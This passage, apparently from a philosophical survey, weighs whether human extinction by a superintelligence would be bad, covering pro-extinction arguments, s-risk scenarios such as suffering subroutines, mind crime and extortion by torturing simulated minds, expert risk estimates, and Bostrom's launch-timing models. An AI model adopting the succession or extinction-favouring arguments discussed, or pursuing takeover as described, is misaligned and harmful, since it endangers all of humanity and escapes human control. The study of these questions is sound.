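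In the family comparison, parents may feed their own children first, but the neighbours' children still matter. Similarly, partiality can make it reasonable for humans to refuse to be replaced, as a small country may defend itself against a larger and happier one. But it does not show that the world would contain less of value if happier AIs replaced humans.

Our sense of kinship might also extend to machines. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec called future robots our "mind children". Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that creating them could make our lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after we die. This is Scheffler's collective afterlife with robots in place of later human generations. It suggests that successors could continue some of the victims' projects after the victims die. The machines might be interested in a physicist's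 unfinished theory, but a cancer researcher's work would lose its point once nobody could get cancer.

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on machine learning, argued more boldly for succession in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable for four reasons: humanity has no unified view of what should happen, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He thought we could choose whether to regard these successors as our offspring and be proud of them. Even if all four reasons are correct, they show only that machines will probably become powerful, not that the machines will be conscious, that they will use their power well, or that anyone needs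 to die.

Christiano prefers AI that serves our aims because it keeps the choice open. People could study machine consciousness for a century, meet possible successors, and still decide to hand over the world. If a superintelligence kills everyone first, nobody can correct a mistake about p or q. Barnett replies that keeping humans in charge is not neutral, because it favours human values, and that today's people will die and leave the world to others anyway. But those others could still reconsider, whereas an unconscious civilisation that replaced us might last a billion years with nobody to notice the mistake.

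## Could extinction be better than survival?

Most of the views so far treat an empty world as bad or neutral. Pro-extinctionists think it would be better than a world with people, but hardly any of them want someone to bring it about by force. Mantella's survey of the debate, *La dictadura del futuro*, reports that all the writers he cites think murdering everyone would be a terrible crime. Most of the pro-extinctionists among them want humanity to die out by having no children, or would do nothing to hasten extinction. They can condemn the sudden case as mass murder and still think the resulting world is better.

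### Benatar's asymmetry

The best-known modern argument is David Benatar's. It rests on four claims about pain and pleasure, which Benatar, in *Every Conceivable Harm*, uses to compare a person's existence with that person's never existing:

| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present: bad | Absent: good |
| Pleasure | Present: good | Absent: not bad |

In the first row, never existing has the advantage, since no pain is better than some. In the second row, Benatar denies that existing has the advantage. Pleasure is good for the person who feels it, but its absence isn't bad if nobody is there to miss it. Never existing therefore has the only advantage, which makes coming into existence always a harm, even for someone whose only pain in a long and happy life is one headache.

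Benatar defends the table by arguing that it explains four common judgments. Most people think we have a duty not to create miserable people but no duty to create happy ones. It seems strange to have a child for the child's own benefit, but not strange to avoid having one because the child would suffer. If a child suffers, its parents can regret for its sake that they had it, but a childless couple can't regret anything for the sake of a happy child who never existed. We also feel sad for people who suffer in distant countries, but not for the happy people who could have existed on an uninhabited island.

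Roberts observes that if what we ought to do follows from which outcome is better, an anti-natalist who accepts the table must call extinction obligatory, even if everyone who would have come later would have been happy.

Thaddeus Metz objects that we can't compare the two columns without knowing how much pain and pleasure the life contains. Benatar replies that the amounts make no difference, because existing has no advantage that could outweigh the pain. David Boonin imagines a Lucky Child who would feel a million units of pleasure and a hundred units of pain. He accepts that the table implies even this life is a harm, so he rejects the table and offers other principles to explain the four judgements. Benatar answers that Boonin's principles explain only the judgement about duties.

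Campbell Brown, a philosopher at Glasgow, finds some of Benatar's verdicts dubious and points to his remark that we should be indifferent between a life with no bad in it and never existing. Suppose one possible life contains only a single mild pleasure, and another is superb apart from one headache. On Benatar's view, the first is as good as never existing, and never existing is better than the second. The life with one mild pleasure then seems preferable to the superb life, which is very hard to believe.

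Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, accepts all four cells but denies that they make never existing better. On her view, pain counts against an outcome whether or not the sufferer ever exists, but pleasure has value only if the person who would feel it exists at some time. Suppose Jane would have a very happy life with some pain. If she exists, her pleasure counts, and her life is better than never existing. If she never exists, her pleasure has no value but her pain would still have been bad, so never existing is better. The ranking therefore depends on which outcome is used as the standard, and Draper sees no reason to favour either. She concludes that the outcomes are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

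Benatar could reply that we should compare the two outcomes only by the standards they share. But that means counting Jane's pain and ignoring her pleasure, which seems hard to justify to anyone who doesn't already agree with him. If Draper is right, we have no reason to welcome or regret extinction for the sake of the people whose happy lives it would prevent.

The table also doesn't show that extinction would be better, because Benatar is asking what is good for each possible person, not whether that person's life makes the world better. Yet Mogensen quotes a passage in which Benatar concludes that a world without any more people, or any other conscious life, would be better all things considered. To conclude this, he must assume that nothing else about a world with people, such as knowledge or beauty, outweighs the harm to them. His second argument, that even the best lives contain much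 more bad than people notice, would help support this assumption. Neither argument supports killing anyone, because he thinks a life that was not worth starting may still be worth continuing.

### Pessimism from Schopenhauer to Crisp

Benatar belongs to a longer tradition. Arthur Schopenhauer, an early nineteenth-century German philosopher, held that a blind will drives all living things and keeps them swinging between pain and boredom. According to Mantella, however, Schopenhauer never argued that people have a moral duty to stop having children. Eduard von Hartmann hoped for the end of all life in the universe but did not say how it might happen. Philipp Mainländer recommended that humanity end itself, though he advised suicide only for people who could no longer bear to live.

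In 1933 the Norwegian philosopher Peter Wessel Zapffe called human intelligence an error of nature, an organ that had grown so large it harmed its owner. He thought it lets us see how bad our condition is, and that we cope by shutting most of this out of our minds. He concluded that we should stop having children. The Argentine philosopher Julio Cabrera also opposes having children, but he treats extinction only as a result of not having them. He thinks we should not actively promote extinction, though perhaps we need not do everything possible to avoid it.

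These writers depend on the claim that ordinary life is bad, but most people say they are happy. Zapffe could answer that these people are deceiving themselves. That may be true of some, but if he treats every report of happiness as self-deception, it is hard to imagine what evidence could count against his theory.

Roger Crisp, an Oxford philosopher, makes a more modest argument, which holds even if most lives are very good. In a New Statesman essay (2021), he imagined that an asteroid is about to end all life on Earth and that you could deflect it. Survival would bring enormous suffering, both for humans and for the other sentient creatures who vastly outnumber us. In a passage quoted by BioEdge (2025), he added that one could reasonably hold that no amount of good can make up for an hour of torture. If so, letting the asteroid hit might be best. Crisp concluded only that extinction might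 be good and that we should think about the question more.

Crisp, in *Pessimism about the future*, defends this conclusion against the objection that moments of agony could be made up for if they came far apart. An hour of torture spread over eighty years would come to one second about every eight days. Many people might accept that in exchange for a wonderful life. Someone who would refuse the continuous hour, whatever they were offered in return, then has to explain why it is so much worse than the same 3,600 seconds spread out. The reason may be that dread and exhaustion build up over a continuous hour.

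The manner of extinction matters a great deal on Crisp's view. A week of agony for 8.3 billion people comes to about 1.4 trillion hours. He cites an estimate of a quadrillion (10¹⁵) future people. Suppose we count only human torture and treat every hour of it as equally bad. The week-long case would then prevent more torture than it caused only if more than about one in 700 of those future people would otherwise suffer an hour of it. The sudden case would prevent more than it caused if even one future person would otherwise suffer an hour of torture.

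### Would a negative utilitarian destroy the world?

Strict negative utilitarianism is the view that we should minimise suffering and that happiness has no weight of its own. The philosopher R. N. Smart raised the standard objection in 1958. He imagined a ruler with a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly, as the superintelligence does in the sudden case. Everyone alive will suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon would certainly reduce suffering, and a negative utilitarian ruler would have a duty to use it.

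Some philosophers have nevertheless held similar views. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* mentions J. W. N. Watkins, who described himself as a "sort of negative utilitarian", and Clark Wolf, who defends a related principle for decisions about population.

One objection to negative utilitarianism is that it could endorse killing everyone to prevent suffering. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, replies that traditional utilitarianism has a similar problem, because it could endorse killing everyone and replacing them with happier beings. That doesn't make either killing acceptable, but a traditional utilitarian who rejects negative utilitarianism for this reason has to explain why replacement is less of a problem.

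One possible explanation is that extinction is harder to justify on the total view. A painless extinction would deprive people now alive of about 330 billion years of good life, and their replacements would have to make up for that as well as for the lost future. Under strict negative utilitarianism, neither loss counts, so preventing one toothache could justify the same killing. In a world free of suffering, however, a negative utilitarian would have no reason to destroy that world, while a traditional utilitarian would still want to replace its contented inhabitants if happier ones were possible. Knutsson therefore seems right that both theories have the fault, even if not to the same degree.

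Negative utilitarians also have practical reasons not to attempt extinction. In the comments on *Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, readers point out that most people in their community with such views don't endorse causing extinction. Some argue for cooperation and nonviolence, and warn that conflict and careless AI development could increase suffering. A failed attempt might leave billions of survivors in a crueller world. These are good reasons for humans, who would probably fail, but they would apply much less to a superintelligence that was sure to succeed and needed nobody's cooperation.

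A safer response is to change the theory. In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) replaces pleasure and pain with needs, including the need not to suffer, so that the theory no longer demands an end to all sentient life. Others could still rank an empty world as better but add a rule against killing, so that they would refuse to bring that world about.

### Harm to animals and the biosphere

Environmental pro-extinctionists favor human extinction because of what humanity does to other living things. In "The Ethics of Respect for Nature" (1981), the philosopher Paul Taylor suggested that the rest of life on Earth would have good reason to say "Good riddance" if we disappeared. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement asks people to stop having children for the planet's sake. A harsher argument holds that humanity deserves to die out for slavery, the Holocaust and its other atrocities, though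 this would also punish the victims' descendants.

Mantella asks why a flourishing planet should matter if nobody is left to enjoy or use it. This is a fair question about rivers and mountains, but animals can enjoy their own lives. The argument from animal welfare starts with farming. People slaughtered an estimated 68 billion animals for food in 2012, about eight for every person now alive, and many of these animals lived in conditions designed only to maximise production. Human extinction would end farming, but a cheap way of growing meat from cells might also end it without anyone dying.

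The effect on wild animals could outweigh the gain. Many species produce far more young than can survive, and most of those young soon starve or are eaten. If such lives are bad on balance, an increase in wildlife after human extinction would add suffering. Humans are also the only species that might one day help wild animals on a large scale, although nobody knows whether we would. Someone who values wild nature and someone who wants to minimise animal suffering may therefore both welcome human extinction, but the first would hope that wildlife then recovers and the second would hope that it doesn't.

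### When the killer survives

Unlike an asteroid, a superintelligence would still be around after human extinction to decide what happens to the planet. It might cover the land with power stations and computers, destroying most animal life. Anyone who values the biosphere would consider this a disaster, though a strict negative utilitarian might consider it the best result. If the superintelligence left the planet alone, most farmed animals would die of thirst or hunger in their sheds, and wild animals would spread. Or it might create new minds, whose suffering could exceed the suffering that extinction prevented.

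The last possibility is an s-risk. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) define s-risks as risks of severe suffering that would far exceed all the suffering in Earth's history. They cite an estimate that a single star could power 10²⁵ minds. If one in a billion of those minds suffered terribly, there would be 10¹⁶ victims, more than a million for each person now alive.

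Sotala and Gloor describe three ways in which a superintelligence could cause such an outcome:

- **Suffering subroutines.** Evolution seems to have produced pain because it guides behaviour, and a superintelligence might build workers that feel pain for the same reason. Some psychologists think that joy exists mainly to encourage play and exploration, which build up an individual's own skills and resources. A ruler that wanted obedient workers might have no use for it and leave it out.
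- **Mind crime.** To study human psychology or the history of evolution, the system might run simulations so detailed that the creatures in them were conscious, and then delete them. It might also torture simulated minds to extort concessions from a rival that cared about them.
- **Flawed realisation.** The system might get human values mostly right but make one terrible mistake. Some Victorians opposed anaesthetics in childbirth because they feared the drugs would cause improper dreams. A system that learned its values from such people could spread pain in the name of decency.

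The first two could result from indifference alone, or even from a benevolent goal. By one estimate, each second of delay in settling space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives, so a utilitarian superintelligence might use robots that suffer if they were quicker to build than ones that don't.

None of this shows that s-risks are likely. Almost nobody wants suffering for its own sake, and cruelty is often just the easiest way to get something else. Carl Shulman argued that if future civilisations devote even a small share of their resources to producing happiness or suffering as efficiently as possible, a slight bias towards kindness would leave more happiness than suffering. But that assumes someone kind controls part of the resources, and a superintelligence that had killed everyone is unlikely to be kind. Nobody knows which machines can suffer, either. If suffering requires a special kind of self-awareness,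 a superintelligence might create very little accidental suffering.

### Survival worse than extinction

People can also survive into a world that is worse than extinction. Bostrom imagined a future in which digital copies of people work without rest for decades because anxious minds are more productive than happy ones. A dictator with advanced technology could keep prisoners alive indefinitely to punish them. A superintelligence told to keep people alive might refuse to let anyone die and treat every request to die as a fault to repair.

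In one study that Sotala and Gloor cite, most of the seriously ill hospital patients judged being incontinent, needing a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed to be worse than death. They were mostly imagining these conditions, though, and people often cope better than they expect. Slum dwellers in Calcutta reported more satisfaction with their lives than outsiders would probably guess. Poverty or loss of freedom alone may therefore not make survival worse than extinction. The case for preferring extinction is much stronger when the suffering is extreme and people can't escape it even by dying.

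The views disagree about how widespread misery has to be for extinction to be better than survival. Sotala and Gloor distinguish futures in which a minority suffers terribly, miserable lives outnumber happy ones for a time, or miserable lives outnumber happy ones over the whole of history. The table compares each future with extinction, assuming that extinction leaves no suffering minds behind and setting aside what happens to people now alive.

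| View | A minority in torment, most people happy | Misery for an age, greater happiness later | More misery than happiness over all time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | Usually better | Better | Worse |
| Thomas's version of the asymmetry | Neither better nor worse | Neither better nor worse | Worse |
| No happiness outweighs torture | Worse | Worse, if the misery includes torture | Worse, if the misery includes torture |
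| Strict negative utilitarianism | Worse | Worse | Worse |

The first row includes the word "usually" because counting lives ignores how intense the suffering is. If a year of torment is a hundred times as bad as a good year is good, one tormented mind cancels out a hundred happy ones. A future with 2 per cent of minds in torment would be worse than extinction even on the total view.

People who value humanity for its own sake can also conclude that extinction could be better than survival. Frick, for example, allows that we may not have enough reason to continue humanity if people's lives would be terrible. Even Jonas, who thought humanity must never choose to end, wanted people to survive as responsible agents, and someone in endless agony can hardly be a responsible agent.

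### What the world afterwards would have to be like

Whether a pro-extinctionist should prefer the aftermath of a superintelligent attack depends on which minds exist in it. For a strict negative utilitarian, extinction is better only if

D + A₁ + M₁ < H + A₂ + M₂

D is the suffering of people as they die, and H is the suffering of present and future people if humanity survives. A is the suffering of animals, and M is the suffering of artificial minds. For A and M, 1 means after extinction and 2 means if humanity survives.

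If the sum includes only human suffering, extinction comes out better. The cautious estimate is 130 billion future births. If everyone now alive or yet to be born would suffer severely for a total of one year each, H is about 138 billion years, while D is only about 160 million years, even in the week-long case. But suppose the superintelligence has a one in a billion chance of filling a single star's worth of computers with 10²⁵ minds that each suffer for an hour. The expected suffering is then 10¹⁶ hours, or about 1.1 trillion years, which is eight times as much as H.

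The answer therefore depends on whether a superintelligence that killed us would create more suffering minds than a surviving humanity would. Killing us would suggest that it was indifferent to others, which makes it more likely to create workers and simulations that suffer. On the other hand, Sotala and Gloor warn that a system with almost the right values could cause much more suffering than one whose goals had nothing to do with ours, and a surviving humanity might build such a system while trying to get the values right. Nobody has good estimates of either risk. A negative utilitarian who expects to welcome extinction by superintelligence is assuming that the superintelligence will want no minds other than its own, and that its own mind will not suffer.

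Other pro-extinctionists would set different conditions for welcoming extinction. Benatar's ideal is a world with no conscious life, so he could not welcome successors whose lives contained any pain, even if they were happy. An environmentalist would need the superintelligence to leave the forests and oceans alone, although it would have its own uses for their energy and materials. Someone who objects only to human suffering would need only humans to be gone, but would have to explain why the same pain doesn't matter in an animal or a machine.

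## How much priority should the risk from superintelligence get?

The priority a danger deserves depends on how bad it would be, how likely it is, and how much we can reduce it. There are no past cases from which to calculate the chance of extinction by superintelligence, so every estimate is a matter of judgement.

### How likely do experts think it is?

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its fourth survey in September 2026. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median answer was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent. Across all versions of the question, 51 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance, and 26 per cent at least 25 per cent. *Views on AI Existential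 Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent for the 2023 survey.

These answers also cover futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, so the chance of extinction alone should be lower. They date from December 2024. Only a tenth of the people AI Impacts invited replied, and the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less. The exact wording of the question seems to matter less than these limitations. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that respondents get one of several versions at random, and that the three used in 2023 each had a median of 5 or 10 per cent.

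The answer depends greatly on who is asked. The audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean estimate of 50.5 per cent when asked a similar question beforehand. People who attend an event about human extinction are probably more worried about it than most.

Individual researchers differ just as widely. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called 10 per cent "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that nobody knows how to estimate it (International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives higher figures. Geoffrey Irving,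 formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50 per cent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Averaging these estimates would mean little, because they cover different periods and rest on different assumptions.

Sceptics doubt that such numbers mean anything. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be falsifiable and that the predictions have too little detail to test. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubts that an AI system could easily make a virus able to wipe out humanity, because a single mistake in the sequence, temperature or order of steps can ruin the process. This makes one route to extinction less likely,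 but a superintelligence might find others.

There is more agreement about smaller disasters. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely an AI-driven event with a large death toll or $100 billion in damage was by 2050. The median expert gave it a 62 per cent chance, the median superforecaster (someone with a record of accurate predictions) 70 per cent, and the public 35 per cent. But an event could cause $100 billion in damage without killing anyone, so these figures are weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

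### What does it cost to save a life?

Someone who counts only the people now alive can still give extinction a high priority. Suppose that spending $10 billion would lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point:

0.001 × 8.3 billion people = 8.3 million expected lives saved

$10 billion ÷ 8.3 million ≈ $1,200 per life

The charity evaluator GiveWell has estimated in recent years that its top charities, whose programs include malaria nets and medicines, save a life for roughly $3,000 to $5,500. At $4,500 a life, $10 billion would save about 2.2 million people. The same amount spent on AI risk would save as many if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.027 percentage points. Most of the people whom malaria nets save are small children, who might live another 65 years, while the average person has about 40 years left. If we count years instead of lives, the reduction would have to be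 about 0.044 points.

This comparison depends on a guess about what the money would achieve, but not on any claim about future generations. If $10 billion lowered the risk by only a hundredth of a percentage point, saving each life would cost about $12,000, and malaria nets would be a much better use of the money. There is also plenty of evidence that nets save children, and no comparable evidence for any method of preventing extinction by superintelligence.

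The manner of extinction hardly affects the calculation. If agony counts a hundred times as much as ordinary good life, preventing the week-long case does about 5 per cent more good than preventing the sudden one, so a donor would pay $1,150 instead of $1,200 for the same benefit.

Whether some people would survive matters much more. For someone who counts only the living, killing everyone is ten times as bad as killing a tenth of humanity. On the total view, with the cautious estimate of 130 billion future births, killing everyone is about 280 times as bad if the survivors recover quickly. Someone who counts only the living should therefore spend relatively more on preventing disasters that most of humanity would survive than someone who holds the total view.

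### Bostrom's case for launching

The calculation so far leaves out the lives that AI might save. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) includes them, and counts only people who already exist. Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day, mostly from age-related and other medical causes, and that a superintelligence that served our aims might cure those conditions.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have 40 more years on average. With it, their yearly risk of death would stay at about 0.07 per cent, the present level for healthy twenty-year-olds in rich countries, so they would live another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007). If the chance that the launch kills everyone is x, launching raises life expectancy when

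(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence brought only 20 extra years, people would have 60 years instead of 40, and the limit would be 33 per cent. With three extra years it would be 7 per cent. Better lives raise the limit too, so if life afterwards were twice as good as well as 20 years longer, it would be 67 per cent.

Launching now may beat never launching and still be worse than waiting, because researchers could use the time to make the system safer. Bostrom's next model assumes that the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year. If the launch happens after t years, a person can expect to live

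E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), p₀ is the starting risk, and r is the rate at which that risk falls. The first term gives the years lived before launch. The second multiplies the chance of living to see the launch, the chance that it goes well, and the 1,400 years that would follow.

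During a one-year wait before launch, 2.5 per cent of people die. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year then lowers it by five percentage points, which outweighs the deaths. If the risk starts at 5 per cent, waiting a year lowers it by only half a point, which is too little to outweigh them. The best time to launch, found by setting the derivative of E(t) to zero, is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). The table gives this level and the wait for several starting risks.

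| Fall in risk each year | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 5% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 54% | None | None | None | 20 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Bostrom notes that the longest delays in building superintelligence are worthwhile when safety research progresses at a moderate rate. If progress is very fast, the research is soon finished, and if it is very slow, people die during the delay for little added safety.

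However, the model overstates how many people would die during a short wait. A constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year gives the right average remaining lifespan, 40 years, but the real rate is lower now and will rise as today's population ages. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or 0.75 per cent of humanity. At that rate, with the risk falling by a tenth each year, it would be best to launch when the risk reached about 6 per cent, not 19 per cent. Someone facing a 20 per cent risk should then wait about eleven years instead of eight months.

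### Discounting, caution and the worse off

Bostrom then changes the assumptions one at a time. People who care less about a benefit the further off it is will value centuries of extra life much less, but they will care almost as much about the danger of dying soon. In his original model, with the risk falling by a tenth each year, a discount rate of 3 per cent lowers the launch level from 19 to 15 per cent. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the wait lengthens to about two and a half years.

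If life after a successful launch would also be much better, discounting can have the opposite effect, because an impatient person wants the better life soon. At the same 3 per cent rate, the launch level rises to about 25 per cent if life would be twice as good. But even a life thousands of times as good would raise it only to about 34 per cent, since people must survive the launch to enjoy that life.

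Many people also value the next ten years of their lives more than ten years that they would reach at age 1,390. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once. Including this caution in the model lengthens the waits, but he finds that it doesn't change the overall pattern.

Bostrom thinks that prioritarianism, the view that we should give priority to the worse off, favours an earlier launch. People who are old or ill may not survive a delay, and people with hard lives have less to lose and more to gain. People in poor countries are younger on average, but he says they still have fewer years left than people in rich countries. This argument works only if poor people would receive the new treatments.

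One could object that someone of eighty has had a full life, while a child has not. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and accepts that it would justify much longer delays. He rejects it because he suspects that extra years after seventy seem less valuable mainly due to the illness and loneliness so common in old age. He cites a study of hospital patients aged eighty and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Even if he is right, Scanlon's priority for the worse off could favour the child.

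Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once researchers can directly study a system capable of superintelligence. He therefore suggests moving quickly until one exists and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. If tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, its makers should launch early if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than fix a date in advance.

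He warns that his models leave out future generations and do not by themselves support any particular policy. He also notes that real governments and companies can't simply choose a date for superintelligence. A badly run pause might push development into secret military projects or less careful countries. It might also become permanent, or allow better computer chips to accumulate and make progress more sudden when development resumes.

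### What his critics say

Häggström's complaint about consent applies to any launch that most of humanity has not approved. He also thinks that leaving out future people lets Bostrom present a reckless conclusion and then disown it as merely the result of a calculation. Finally, he says that most people don't want what the model assumes they want. He expects that few would accept even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to a thousand.

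People may be mistaken about what is good for them, as patients sometimes are when they refuse a safe operation. But many want things besides a long life, and the model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves most of those out. Readers make this point in the discussion below the online version. One writes that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Another argues that, by the paper's reasoning, any earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on tiny chances of immortality.

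Bostrom replies there that concern for one's children favours a later launch, while concern for one's parents favours an earlier one. He admits he has set aside the wish for the world to continue. He also says he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, but thinks its implications are worth working out.

A footnote in his paper says that x can stand for the expected fraction of people who die at launch, as well as for the chance that everyone does, which creates a further problem. Suppose a superintelligence was certain to kill 97 per cent of humanity and would give the other 3 per cent 1,400 years each. Average remaining life would rise from 40 years to 42, so this would be an improvement according to the simplest model, but almost everyone would call it an atrocity. The model shows when a gamble lengthens the average life, but not that anyone may take it.

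### Safety or speed on the total view

On the total view, it matters far more whether humanity has a long future than whether that future starts soon. Bostrom argued this in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). The stars will last for billions of years, so even a long delay would lose only a small part of the future. If a good future would last a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1 per cent of it, which is no worse than a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of losing it all. A total utilitarian should therefore accept a very long delay for a small gain in safety, even though Bostrom calculated that many lives are lost with every second that we delay settling space. He also noted that someone who cares only about existing people has more reason to hurry, an idea he develops in his 2026 paper.

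Waiting has a cost even on the total view, since something else might destroy humanity in the meantime. Bostrom cites a model published by Binder in 2021, which weighs that danger against the risk of launching. If h is the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, and superintelligence would end those dangers, the best time to launch is when its own risk has fallen to

h ÷ (h + r)

With h at 0.1 per cent and the launch risk falling by a tenth each year, the risk at which to launch is just under 1 per cent. Someone facing a 20 per cent risk should therefore wait about 29 years. If other dangers were ten times as great, they should launch when the risk reached about 9 per cent. Thorstad's doubts about how long humanity would last matter less here than when we compare extinction with malaria, because the size of the future multiplies the losses from both the launch and the other dangers.

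Matthew Barnett objected in 2025 that people who want to delay AI often borrow the argument of "Astronomical Waste" without noticing that an AI that kills everyone may build a civilisation, whereas an asteroid that kills everyone may leave none. He compares the AI case to one generation replacing another. He thinks most people who want a delay are instead relying on a preference for the human species, which he calls speciesist. He also thinks existing people have a good reason to favour speed if the risk is below about 15 per cent, because AI might cure the diseases that will otherwise kill them.

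His objection can be added to Binder's model. If successors made up for half of the lost future, a failed launch would be half as bad, and the total utilitarian should launch at a risk of about 2 per cent instead of 1. If they made up for nine-tenths, the acceptable risk would be about 9 per cent. To reach the 19 per cent in Bostrom's model of existing people, they would have to make up for about 95 per cent. On Christiano's tentative guess that they would recover a quarter of the loss, Barnett's point raises the acceptable risk very little.

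Barnett would answer that nobody has good grounds for that guess, so a total utilitarian can't tell whether preventing an AI takeover is good or bad for the distant future. But this uncertainty is a reason to wait, since waiting keeps open the choice that Christiano wanted to preserve.

### What rights, complaints and suffering would require

Defenders of rights would begin with limits on AI companies. If people have a right not to face a serious risk without their agreement, a government should stop a company from launching a dangerous AI system, just as it would stop a factory from poisoning a river, even if there are cheaper ways to save lives. The company should also pay to make its system safe, since it creates the danger. This right is much less useful for deciding how a charity should divide its money between AI, asteroids and malaria.

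Contractualists, who compare individual complaints, may disagree with the cost-per-life calculation. Lowering the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point gives the average person about 15 extra days of expected life. The $10 billion cost comes to $1.20 for each person alive, so few people could reasonably object to paying their share. But suppose the same money could save 2.2 million children who are already dying. Each child would gain about 65 years, far more than any individual's 15 days. A contractualist who won't add complaints together would save the children, even though lowering the extinction risk would yield more than twice as many years of life in total. Each child's claim would be much weaker if the money bought malaria nets and nobody knew which children they would save.

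On the equivalence view, a refuge for survivors is worth only the lives it saves. Suppose a refuge costs $10 billion, shelters 10,000 people, and has a one in ten chance of being needed. It then saves 1,000 lives in expectation, at $10 million each. An equivalence theorist would not build it at that price, but a total utilitarian might, because those 10,000 people could restart humanity. A refuge would probably fail against a superintelligence, since a machine able to find and kill everyone else could presumably find the refuge too. An equivalence theorist also would not spend money to prevent a freely chosen extinction in which people lived out their lives contentedly.

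People who care mainly about suffering would spend less on preventing extinction as such and more on preventing s-risks. For instance, they might pay researchers to design systems that fail harmlessly, so that a small error in an AI's goals could not lead to vast numbers of suffering minds. They might also fund research into which machines can suffer. Whether they should favour delaying superintelligence depends on what would happen during the delay. More time could help people avoid such errors, or it could help a cruel government take control of the technology.

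### Can extinction get too much attention?

The philosophers Nicholas Agar and Murilo Vilaça warn about threats that attract too much attention. Extinction could be one of them, since it is easier to write a headline about the end of the world than about a flawed benefits system, and the more time politicians spend on extinction, the less they have for other problems.

AI poses many other serious risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, including cyberattacks, unemployment and the concentration of power. For 18 of them, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10 per cent or more if current trends continue. The study's examples of catastrophic harm are more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Even with practical safeguards, the experts put the chance above 5 per cent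 for all 24.

Counting lives alone does not justify giving these 18 dangers more attention than extinction. If each had a 10 per cent chance of killing a million people, their combined expected toll would be 1.8 million. A 0.1 per cent chance of extinction has an expected toll of 8.3 million. Extinction would have the smaller expected toll only if its chance were below about 0.02 per cent, which is far lower than the estimates of most experts who give a figure.

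The warning is stronger if it is about what we can do, because engineers know how to fix many faults in current systems, but nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe. A million dollars might therefore do more good if spent on current systems, even if superintelligence is the larger danger and deserves more money overall. But there is little sign that worry about extinction crowds out other concerns among the public, who ranked it sixth of eight issues in the survey by Coleman and colleagues. The two kinds of work also overlap. When we test whether a system can break into a bank's computers, we learn something about whether it could escape from its makers.

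### The calls to slow down

In 2026 the heads of leading AI companies began to speak in favour of slowing down AI development. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article reports that in September Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development and for independent evaluators to help assess models. Sam Altman of OpenAI told his staff that he was open to a slower pace. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development.

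The effect of a slowdown depends on when it happens and how people use it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) analyses a single laboratory's decision about whether to pause. An extra month of research makes later development safer, but existing systems stay dangerous during that month. The pause is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from later development by more than the risk it adds by prolonging the current stage. The calculation changes if computing power keeps growing, because a laboratory that waits will have more of it when it resumes.

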